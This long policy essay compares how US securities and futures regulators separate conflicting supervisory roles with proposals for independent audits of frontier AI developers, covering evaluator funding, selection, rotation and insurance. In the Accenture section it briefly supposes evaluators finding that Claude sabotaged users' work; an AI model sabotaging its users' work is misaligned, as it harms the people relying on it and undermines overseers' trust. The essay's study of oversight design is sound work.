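US law requires every securities self-regulatory organization (SRO) to examine its members and enforce the rules against them. A broker that belonged to ten exchanges could therefore face ten similar examinations. In 1975 Congress let the SEC excuse SROs from overlapping work, and the agency adopted two rules the next year. Under Rule 17d-1, the SEC can name one SRO to check whether a broker meets the financial requirements. Rule 17d-2 lets the SROs propose their own division of other duties, such as checking sales practices. If the SEC approves the plan, an SRO is no longer responsible for the duties it has handed over.

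Exchanges later also used Rule 17d-2 for the routing brokers that many of them own, which send customers' orders to another exchange when the price there is better. In *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2* (2019), the SEC approved a plan between FINRA and the exchange NYSE Chicago, mainly to make FINRA responsible for the exchange's affiliated routing broker, Archipelago Securities, if it joined the exchange as a member. The order justifies the plan by lower costs and better coordination and doesn't mention a conflict of interest, although the plan also moved much of the broker's supervision to a body outside its corporate group.

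FINRA took over responsibility for certain federal rules and for any exchange rule similar enough to its own that it could examine brokers without developing new standards or procedures. The exchange remained responsible for its more unusual rules. This division is sensible for ordinary members, but it leaves an exchange enforcing some of its rules against its own broker. The SEC's *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2* (2024), an order covering Nasdaq and a sister exchange, addresses this by making FINRA responsible for routing brokers' compliance even with rules that have no FINRA equivalent. FINRA does not refer apparent violations back to the exchanges.

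Brokers do not choose their examiners under these plans. The SEC's *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2* (2026) covers FINRA and 29 exchanges, and applies to rules on handling orders and reporting trades. FINRA examines its own members. If the plan doesn't settle who examines a broker, the exchanges the broker belongs to decide by majority vote and try to share the work evenly. The plan transfers only the examination of firms, and each exchange remains fully responsible for policing trading on its own market, including watching for manipulation.

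### Examining an affiliated futures broker

Futures exchanges also divide up examinations. Under a joint program from 1984, each broker that belongs to several SROs has one lead examiner, which checks that the broker has enough capital and keeps customers' money separate from its own. Mergers have left only two lead examiners. CME examines the brokers that clear trades through it, and the National Futures Association (NFA) examines the rest.

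The CFTC would bar an exchange from being the lead examiner of its own affiliate. No exchange has tried to be one, and CME asked the NFA to examine its jointly owned broker. All six commenters on the question in 2023, including CME, agreed with the principle. The ban would therefore change little at first, but it would make a voluntary practice binding. An exchange would also have to give another self-regulatory organization the rest of its periodic supervision of the affiliate, including on-site examinations and the review of financial statements.

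The exchange would remain responsible for that SRO's performance, whereas a stock exchange is not responsible for duties it hands over under Rule 17d-2. Suppose the NFA overlooks a $5 million shortfall in customers' money at an exchange's affiliate. The CFTC asks whether the exchange should be liable for any such failure, or only if it was negligent in choosing the examiner. The first standard seems harsh, because the exchange would be liable for mistakes in work the law forbade it to do. The second might almost never apply, since choosing the NFA would rarely be negligent.

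Because the exchange remains liable, it has a reason to give the examiner good information and to notice poor work. The same arrangement would suit AI. If an outside audit relieved a developer of responsibility for a dangerous model, the developer would have less reason to keep running its own tests or to tell the auditor about weaknesses.

### Lighter rules for brokers

Exchanges also have to monitor brokers during the trading day. If customers have lost heavily by noon, the exchange compares the losses with the broker's resources and decides whether to call the broker, its lead examiner or the CFTC. The CFTC would let even an exchange that owns the broker keep this work. The exchange could hire a regulatory service provider or do the monitoring itself, with separate staff, systems and offices and a record of each conflict.

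The agency considered requiring an outside provider here, but judged that procedures would be enough and would cost less. No commenter had asked for such a requirement. The agency also thinks affiliated brokers can bring efficiencies and wider access to markets, and its chairman, Michael Selig, has called for the "minimum effective dose of regulation."

The weakness of this approach is that the exchange still makes the hardest decision, which is whether to call the regulator about its affiliate. A call could damage the affiliate's business within hours, so staff who are unsure have a reason to wait. But the exchange can see its customers' positions as they change, and a slower outsider might act too late. AI developers are in a similar position with models already in use. Their own staff are usually best placed to spot an attack or a malfunction within minutes, while an outside body can more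 easily take over the periodic examination.

### An annual certificate

The CFTC would be stricter with an affiliate that trades for itself, because it thinks an exchange "cannot credibly verify its own compliance" in that case. An independent provider would monitor both the affiliate and the exchange's handling of conflicts. Each year, it would certify to the CFTC, and to the exchange's board or a compliance official, that the affiliate met its conditions and the exchange was following its conflict procedures. The provider would have to support each certification with documents and analysis.

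The affiliate would lose its right to trade if the certificate did not arrive, or if the exchange or the provider found during the year that the affiliate no longer met the conditions. Nobody would have to prove that the affiliate had harmed anyone, and the exchange could not keep it trading by putting off a decision.

The CFTC has not decided what should happen next. It asks whether the affiliate should have to close its positions immediately, and when it might resume trading. Closing immediately could hurt customers. A market maker that sold 50,000 contracts in an afternoon might move the price sharply, and in some contracts nobody else may be quoting. The agency also asks what should happen if the exchange's chief regulatory officer disagrees with the provider about how well it handles conflicts of interest.

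The provider would take over only some of the tasks in which the exchange has a conflict. One of the conditions requires it to judge whether the affiliate was making improper bets. But the exchange would still investigate suspected manipulation and decide on punishment, even though the CFTC considers this the most fundamental conflict.

Few bodies could do the work. Under the CFTC's existing rules, a regulatory service provider must be either a registered futures association (the NFA is the only one) or another registered exchange, trading platform or clearinghouse. A rival exchange would be independent of the affiliate's owner, but it would learn a lot about a competitor and might gain from refusing the certificate.

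### Letting brokers choose an examiner

CME would still examine the affiliate's rivals, so the ban on examining an affiliate does not help them. The CFTC considered moving all of their examinations to the NFA, as law professor Ronald Filler had suggested. It decided against this because an exchange learns about the financial health of the firms trading on it by examining them, and might miss a growing risk without that information.

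Instead, any futures broker could choose the NFA as its lead examiner, whether or not its current examiner had an affiliate. The NFA runs no market, so it has nothing to gain from a broker's secrets. The broker would have no right to choose an exchange, and the written standards would stay the same.

A move would take effect at the start of the next examination cycle or six months after the request, whichever was later. A broker that applied on January 10 and whose next cycle began on March 1 would normally move on July 10. If many brokers applied at once, the committee that runs the joint program could spread the moves over up to a year from each request, so that the NFA had time to hire and train examiners. A broker that moved would have to stay for three full cycles, or about four and a half years.

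The CFTC hopes these choices will show how much brokers trust their examiners. It already publishes each broker's lead examiner every month, so anyone could see if brokers were steadily leaving CME. But they might leave because they feared CME would favor its affiliate, or because they expected the NFA to be more lenient. The agency acknowledges that this pattern might indicate a "race to the bottom."

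The lock-in would stop a broker from switching each time an examination looked likely to go badly, but a broker could still choose the more lenient examiner once and stay there. The records of the brokers that moved might help explain why they did. Distrust of CME would be the more likely reason if most had clean records and competed directly with CME's affiliate, while a search for leniency would be more likely if most had recently failed examinations. Even when the motive is good, moving would lose what CME's staff have learned from examining a firm for years, and the NFA would have to start again.

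A developer choosing an AI auditor would have more room than the futures broker to look for a lenient one. The broker would have one alternative to its assigned examiner, and both would apply the same written standards. AI auditors have no common standards, and a developer can approach as many of them as it likes.

### Outside audits of AI

Several US measures would bring outside auditors to AI developers. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so an auditor hired on time may have to plan its work before it knows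 the standards.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys state and federal legislation on these organizations, which are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, so they have a stake in the subject, but they are skeptical of how quickly lawmakers have taken up the idea.

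Of the state laws described here, Illinois's SB 315 has the firmest requirement. It became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to have "qualified professionals" independently audit their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September, sets up a way to approve auditors but doesn't require anyone to use them. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate verification organizations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want the designation must obtain it by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

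The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would combine the two approaches. Organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large frontier developers every six months to verify that the developers were mitigating catastrophic risks. The bill has not become law. The table compares these measures with the CFTC's proposal.

| Measure | Status | Who approves the checker | What the check covers | Effect of a failed check |
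|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC's annual certificate | Proposed rule | The CFTC, by limiting who may serve | The affiliate's conditions and the exchange's conflict procedures | The affiliate must stop trading |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Unclear; the companies hire the auditors | Presumably internal controls, with standards due in January | No legal bar, since the commitments are voluntary |
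| Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual audits from 2028 | Kalkar and colleagues mention no licensing body | Catastrophic risk assessments | None that they describe |
| California SB 813 | Law; developers need not take part | The Government Operations Agency | The state checks the organization; no developer has to be audited | None required, since a developer needs no verification |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | The Department of Commerce | Whether developers are mitigating catastrophic risks | None that they describe |

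California's designation is the easiest to misread. It would certify that an organization was qualified to evaluate AI, but would not cover any particular model. It could still matter if customers, insurers or government buyers refused to deal with a developer that had no report from a designated organization.

Other measures are more tentative. Connecticut's pilot program, passed in May, lets the state select up to five organizations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether verification organizations would be feasible and useful. Kalkar and colleagues think most US measures are too narrow because they focus on catastrophic risks at the largest developers. The same model might draft emails for one business and screen job applicants for another, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside check.

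### A regulator above both parties

If an exchange and its service provider disagreed about an affiliate, the CFTC could examine the evidence and discipline whichever was at fault. The AI industry has mostly lacked a regulator with these powers. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early-warning threshold, each published its view, and nobody had the authority to read the unredacted evidence and settle the dispute. The European Union's AI Office is probably the closest equivalent.

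A regulator would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US markets. It would be a nonprofit so that it could keep pace with the industry, but the government would have final approval of its standards. It could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. Such inspection can fail, as it did when the SEC supervised FINRA and both missed Madoff's fraud, but a second body would at least have the power to ask how an auditor had reached its conclusion.

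### Rules to test against

FINRA could take over the examination of NYSE Chicago's broker because it already knew how to test compliance with the same rules. Any two competent examiners should fail a broker that must hold $10 million in capital and has $9 million. Two AI auditors, however, might agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a developer had reached a threshold, as METR and Anthropic nearly did over an estimate just below two.

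Kalkar and colleagues report that many of the bills acknowledge a lack of standards for AI tools and of authorities that could assess the verification organizations. The bills rely instead on existing federal, state and international guidance. Until better standards exist, an auditor can check whether a developer has followed its own safety policy, but a developer with a weak policy would pass more easily than one with a strict policy.

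Finance has vague rules too. The provider that certifies an affiliated market maker would have to decide whether the market maker's trading was "reasonably calculated" to contribute to a fair and orderly market. The provider would at least have trading records and years of earlier decisions about market makers.

An AI audit is also limited by the evidence available to the auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Nobody yet knows how to conduct an audit at either of the top two levels, so a law requiring audits now could not require that much certainty from them.

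### What happens without a certificate

Under the CFTC's proposal, an affiliate cannot trade without a certificate, so delay hurts the exchange. An AI developer can usually launch a model before an audit is finished unless someone stops it. A rule could reverse this by forbidding developers to release a model, or use it widely inside the company, without a current certificate.

The certificate would have to lapse more often than once a year. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined. A developer that released a model every two months would release about six between annual audits and three between six-monthly ones. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds. For example, a finding that a model couldn't run a long cyberattack might expire when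 the developer gave it better tools or a longer memory. Small updates would need a quicker check, or auditors would spend most of their time on changes that didn't affect safety.

Automatic consequences also give the certifier a reason to pass doubtful cases, because a refusal shuts down part of the client's business and may end the certifier's contract. Some refusals would be mistakes, and withdrawing a model that hospitals or businesses already relied on could itself do harm. A narrower rule would reduce both problems. If a certificate lapsed, the developer could keep running its existing models under closer monitoring, but it could not release a more capable model or use it internally until an auditor had approved it.

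## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

A developer that needs an auditor's approval before it can release a model will care a great deal about which auditor it gets. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, separate ownership removes only part of the conflict of interest. The auditor has no stake in the model's success, but it wants the fee and wants the developer to hire it again next year.

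Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities, though they did not own the agencies. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank could try another agency if the first did not give its securities the top rating. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who had relied on those ratings lost money when the housing market collapsed.

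A developer that shops around for an auditor can get a dangerous model passed even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing such a model. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that keeps trying until someone passes the model will succeed 67% of the time. Real auditors would often make the same mistakes, which would lower that figure, but a developer might also learn which auditor was the most lenient and try that one first.

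Supporters of private certification argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition gives verifiers a reason to keep their standards current. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarizes this case but objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. Competition would then reward verifiers for giving developers what they want, and a developer in a hurry may want an evaluation that is easy to pass.

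### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, the state has required yearly audits of factories with a high potential for pollution. A private auditor measures what the factory releases into the air and water and reports to the state's pollution control board, which can order a factory to close. Factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors.

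Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, the trial changed the system in four ways during 2009 and 2010:

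- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they received nothing from the plant.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in chimney smoke. The technicians' measurements put the true figure at about 59%. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness, since careless errors should have gone in both directions.

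Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. The plants responded by polluting less. A separate survey after the trial found their pollution was about 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

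The trial assigned plants to the new system at random, so it is strong evidence that the package worked. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the reform did more than attract honest people.

The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and rechecks together. The pool's fee was also higher than many plants had been paying, so some auditors may have measured more carefully because they could now afford to. The accuracy bonuses began a year later, but comparing the two years can't isolate their effect, because the auditors had also had a year to learn that someone might check their work.

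This gap matters for AI because rechecks are the hardest part to copy. A second technician can measure a chimney's particulate level, and a second team could rerun some of an evaluator's capability tests on the same version of a model. If each result had a one-in-five chance of a recheck, an evaluator who falsified ten results would have only an 11% chance that none were rechecked. But a rerun would not settle whether Anthropic's research had doubled its pace, because METR and the company disagreed mainly about how to read an uncertain estimate. If central payment did little in Gujarat without the rechecks, it might also do little for AI findings that nobody can recheck.

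### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic described its first arrangement for embedded evaluation on September 18, 2026. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), the consulting company Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

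Anthropic will pay for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in the same announcement, the company said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Accenture already had close commercial ties to Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and access to its programming tool, Claude Code, for tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is now the largest user of Claude Code.

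These ties could give Accenture conflicting incentives. As a customer, it has reason to want a safe product, and Anthropic has reason to keep it happy. But Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude. If its evaluators reported that Claude sabotaged users' work, Accenture's consultants would find Claude harder to sell.

The evaluation fees alone probably give Anthropic little influence over Accenture as a whole. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments of $200 million, each payment would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The pressure on Faculty's managers could be much greater, because losing Anthropic would be a serious setback for a new evaluation business. To earn back its own investment, Accenture needs a reputation for honest work that attracts other clients, but it also needs clients soon.

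On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations published an open letter on such arrangements, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter welcomes the developers' interest but sets conditions that the Accenture agreement seems to fail, though it doesn't name Accenture. Under these conditions, an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer and should have funding that it can expect to keep after an unflattering finding.

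Kalkar and colleagues object to the broader practice of letting developers choose their evaluators and set the terms. They argue that if this becomes normal, evaluations will serve developers rather than the businesses and members of the public who rely on AI. They also report that disputes over publication were already threatening the independence of embedded evaluations.

In its favor, the agreement gives Anthropic a large evaluator now, while a public fund could take years to set up. By October, Anthropic was also working with METR and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and was in early discussions with several others. If Accenture consistently missed problems that the other organizations found, people would notice, provided that all of them tested similar things and could publish the results.

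### Evaluators that live on donations

According to its website, METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic therefore can't cut METR's income by withholding payment, though it can still end METR's access to its models.

Donations can come from people whose wealth depends on the developers. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, 6% from those of OpenAI employees, and nothing from the companies themselves. The donors attached no restrictions, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder control over what it writes. It allows itself to do paid evaluations if it discloses them, but it had done none when it last updated the policy.

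An employee who donates shares or the proceeds from them has much less control over an evaluator than a client does. The donor may never see a draft, and if one donor stops giving, the evaluator loses only part of its funding. But if a scandal sharply reduced Anthropic's value, its employees might have less to give, and Transluce's managers presumably know this.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees a wider pattern among the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He compares this to oil companies paying for an environmental watchdog through a foundation. He also quotes METR's test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details.

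Personal ties are harder to trace than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic were held to the same independence standard as auditors, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. Gyges credits METR with candor about the problem but concludes that it is not meaningfully independent.

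METR recently disagreed in public with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which counts against the harshest version of this criticism. The disagreement would not persuade every skeptic, because many donors to AI safety organizations worry about catastrophic risks, and an evaluator that depends on them may have some reason to report alarming results. Developers' fees and these donations may therefore bias evaluators in opposite directions.

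### Changing who chooses and pays

Several proposals would weaken the tie between developer and evaluator. Each leaves some dependence in place.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy alone | Possibly the developer | Developers, through a fund | Evaluators still compete to please developers if developers choose |
| Assignment | A public or independent body | A fund or the developer | Evaluators need the body's approval and the developer's cooperation |
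| Limits on equity and revenue | The developer | The developer | Fees below the limit, and hopes of future work |
| Rotation | The developer or an independent body | The developer or a fund | Fees until the term ends |
| Mandatory insurance | Mainly the insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer wants to keep the customer |

#### A levy and a fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make developers pay into a common fund in advance. An independently governed administrator would set fees according to the expected work, with smaller companies paying less, and a public body would approve the budget. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages, without needing to see their findings. It would also keep a reserve that could pay for repeat tests, something like the rechecks in Gujarat, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could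 block these tests.

Compulsory fees have precedents. Listed US companies and broker-dealers pay for the board that inspects their auditors, and drug companies have helped pay for the government's review of their products since 1992. A voluntary fund would be easier to start but less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

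A levy also leaves evaluators dependent on the industry as a whole. If their income rises with the number of models they assess, they have a financial reason not to recommend that every developer slow down. The administrator could weaken this incentive by paying for permanent teams as well as individual assessments, though developers would then have to fund evaluators even when there are few models to assess. The more immediate obstacle is that only a legislature can make the levy compulsory.

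#### Assignment by an independent body

Under the same proposal, the administrator would also assign evaluators, who would bid by submitting an assessment plan. An allocation committee would first judge their competence, staffing and security, then compare prices only among those that met the standard. If several qualified, it would rotate the work among them or choose by open competition. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement.

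In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to rate certain new securities. Congress instead required the SEC to study the plan, and the SEC never set up such a system. This suggests that assignment can be hard to enact even after issuer-paid ratings have contributed to a financial crisis.

Assignment works best when many people can do the job about equally well, as many auditors in Gujarat could. Few teams can test whether a model would help an expert build a biological weapon, and fewer still can handle the results securely. A committee with only one competent candidate would have no choice to make. If it picked a weaker team to be fair, the evaluation could suffer. The committee's members would also need to understand the work, so they might come from the same small group as the bidders.

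The UK's financial regulator uses a more modest version. It can require a company to undergo and pay for a review by a "skilled person", whom either the regulator or the company appoints. An AI regulator could start by appointing evaluators only for the most dangerous capabilities or after a serious incident, which would require far fewer of them.

#### Limits on equity and revenue

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum would also bar developers from owning or governing evaluators, and bar any payment that depends on the findings. These limits are fairly easy to check, but they don't cover ordinary fees.

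The international ethics code for accountants also requires an audit firm to take extra precautions if it earns more than 15% of its revenue from one listed client for two years running, and generally to resign if this continues for five years. A specialist AI evaluator would struggle to stay below such a limit. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, and an evaluator that earned all its revenue from them in equal shares would get about 17% from each.

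A large consulting company would easily meet the limit, as the figures for Accenture show, but its other business with a developer could be worth far more than the evaluation. A cap on revenue therefore favors diversified companies, while the forum's ban on other significant business favors specialists. Applying both rules strictly would leave few candidates until evaluators found more customers outside the frontier developers.

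A rival's investment in an evaluator creates a different conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the forum's AEF-1 standard forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. He gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an investor in Anthropic's position could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

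#### Rotation

An evaluator that knows it must leave after a few years has less reason to protect its relationship with the developer. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change every five years, and EU law generally requires listed companies to replace the whole audit firm after ten years. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotation as one way to divide assignments among qualified evaluators.

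Each time a developer replaced its AI evaluator, a lot of knowledge would be lost. METR could judge Anthropic's August report partly because it had reviewed the February one, and a new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Rotating only the people who lead the evaluations would preserve more of this knowledge, but their organization would still want to keep the client. If the developer chose each new evaluator, it could also wait for a strict one's term to end and then hire a lenient one.

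#### Insurance

AI Frontiers would replace developer-paid certification with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would have to pay claims out of its own capital, so it would have a financial reason to examine the models carefully. It could charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover a model until the developer fixed it.

Insurers may care about moderate losses but have little reason to distinguish between large and enormous ones. If a policy covers up to $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $50 billion of damage, so the premium won't reflect the extra $49 billion. Raising the limit would help until insurers could no longer find enough capital. They also have few serious AI accidents on which to base their prices, and competition for customers could tempt them to assume that the risk is low.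 Most would have to hire AI evaluators to advise them, so they would still need to find independent ones.

### Too few independent experts

Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them, so strict rules on past employment would exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1's checklist for asking only whether an evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. METR could accurately answer "No" for the staff member who was discussing a job with Anthropic, although it disclosed those discussions separately. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

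Scientific journals commonly ask about recent competing interests. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, considers those from the previous 48 months. Disclosing interests over the same period would be a very small burden for AI evaluators. A four-year ban on evaluating a former employer would be a much larger one, because a researcher's knowledge of the developer's systems may be out of date by the time the ban ends.

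When US heart associations write medical guidelines, an expert with a relevant commercial tie, including one to a competing manufacturer, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee design and run tests of OpenAI's models while colleagues without such ties decided what the results meant. A small organization might not have enough staff without ties to do this.

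The shortage should ease as more people train. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their fund on training and on grants for new evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion, which may add trained evaluators sooner than any public fund would. But many of those evaluators would learn the work on Anthropic's models while Anthropic paid for it.

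## Separate ownership and the case for keeping evaluators inside

Information barriers, protected reporting lines and outside certificates all leave the conflicting functions with one owner. A stronger remedy is to forbid common ownership. When the CFTC's staff asked about affiliates in 2023, two advocacy groups favored a ban or something close to it, and most of the industry opposed it. The agency eventually proposed a ban with an exception for affiliates that meet certain conditions.

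### The arguments over a ban

Slocum's *Comments to CFTC On Affiliation*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, asked the agency to prohibit exchanges and clearinghouses from operating with affiliates of any kind, including brokers. To enforce such a ban, a regulator has to know who the affiliates are. Slocum pointed out that the US energy regulator took nearly two years to decide whether JP Morgan Chase was affiliated with a large portfolio of energy assets. He proposed requiring each exchange to publish a map of every owner above it with a stake of more than 5%, along with its directors' other affiliations. AI evaluators could publish similar maps even without a ban, but the maps would have to include non-voting shares to capture a stake like Meta's in Scale AI.

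Better Markets (2023), another advocacy group, generally opposed vertical integration in derivatives markets, but called for a study of its effects and suggested safeguards for existing affiliates. One was that a clearinghouse would explain its disciplinary decisions to regulators and the firms affected. This would help if the clearinghouse punished an affiliate's rival too harshly, but not if it never opened a case against the affiliate. Better Markets gave no figures on how often affiliation had caused harm.

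Some exchange operators were nearly as worried about affiliates that trade for themselves. CME Group (2023) wrote that exchanges had once belonged collectively to the firms that traded on them, and later to publicly held companies, but that a single trading firm might now control one. It preferred broad principles to detailed rules for most conflicts, because detailed rules would not cover new ones. But it said that anyone defending an affiliate that trades for itself had "a very heavy burden", and it suggested stringent restrictions on such affiliates.

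CME's example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder also controlled the trading firm Alameda Research. CME had warned the CFTC about this conflict in May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed. FTX had exempted Alameda from the automatic sales that closed other customers' losing positions and let it use billions of dollars of customers' money. The case shows how much damage the conflict can do, but it is weaker evidence for a ban in US markets because FTX's main exchange operated offshore. LedgerX, a CFTC-supervised exchange in the same group, stayed solvent. CME also had a commercial reason to object, since FTX wanted to compete with it.

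Cboe (2023) doubted the need for affiliated market makers but accepted existing principles for affiliated brokers. In a letter about another CFTC proposal, however, Cboe described exchanges that operate alongside a broker or market maker they regulate as the "more significant threat". That description includes brokers, so the two letters aren't entirely consistent.

Most other industry commenters wanted principles instead of bans. According to the CFTC, AEGIS, which runs a swap-trading platform with an affiliated broker, called the existing system "effective in avoiding conflicts of interest." An association of wholesale brokers with similar arrangements warned that overly prescriptive rules could discourage new entrants, and Coinbase wanted changes only where someone had identified a gap. These commenters had a stake in the outcome, although discouraging new entrants would be a real drawback.

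ISDA (2023), a trade association for the derivatives industry, was less satisfied with the existing rules, concluding that they did not sufficiently address the conflict of interest when a clearinghouse supervises its own affiliate. Five of the 24 clearinghouses registered with the CFTC have an affiliate among their members. ISDA's members include large banks, which may have to share the losses if another clearinghouse member defaults, so they have good reason to want strict supervision.

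By the end of 2023, the CFTC had approved one fully integrated group. Bitnomial's parent company owned an exchange, a broker and a market-making firm, and was adding a clearinghouse. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero on Bitnomial's Clearinghouse Application* (Goldsmith Romero, 2023) opposed the decision, which was the first time the commissioners had voted to approve such a structure. A flat ban in 2026 would therefore have meant breaking up a structure the agency had accepted.

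### A ban with an exception

Under the CFTC's default ban, an affiliate has to qualify for the exception before it can trade for its own account. If the CFTC had instead allowed this trading as long as the exchange followed its conflict procedures, it would have had to show that something had gone wrong before it could stop an affiliate from trading. The ban also covers any affiliate that trades for its own account, so an exchange could not avoid the rule by relabeling its trading firm.

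The CFTC justified the exception partly by the need for someone to quote new or obscure contracts. It also argued that limiting the affiliate to market making would remove the main ways of turning the exchange's favors into profit. That argument seems optimistic, because a market maker that never bets on the direction of prices can still earn more if the exchange gives it faster data, which lets it change its quotes before better-informed traders take advantage of them. The agency presumably added other conditions for this reason, including putting the affiliate last in the queue at each price.

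The CFTC believed it had the power to require that the affiliate's capital be independent of the exchange, but decided against it. Such a condition would be hard to enforce when one parent finances both companies. Suppose an exchange pays its parent a $20 million dividend, and a month later the parent puts $20 million into the affiliate. The parent could say the affiliate's money came from another subsidiary, and this would be very hard to disprove because dollars are interchangeable. The CFTC now asks whether an affiliate can ever be financially independent of its exchange.

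Even a workable version of this condition would protect the exchange's finances more than its impartiality. If the affiliate borrowed all its capital from an unrelated bank, its losses would be less likely to drain the exchange. But the parent would still receive the affiliate's profits, so the exchange would have the same reason to favor it.

A developer can punish an AI evaluator it owns by cutting the evaluator's budget. Suppose the evaluator costs $40 million a year. If the developer puts $120 million into an irrevocable trust at the start, it can't use the budget as a threat for three years, although the pressure will return as the money runs out. The trust would protect the evaluator from some retaliation but wouldn't make it financially independent.

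### Nasdaq, FINRA and limits on ownership

US stock markets have separated some of these functions, mostly in stages. The NASD, which had kept Nasdaq after the scandal over odd eighths, began selling it in 2000 and gave up control at the end of 2006, after the SEC approved Nasdaq as an exchange in its own right. The NASD was then a regulator that no longer owned a stock market, but it still had a commercial tie to Nasdaq, which paid it under contract to monitor trading.

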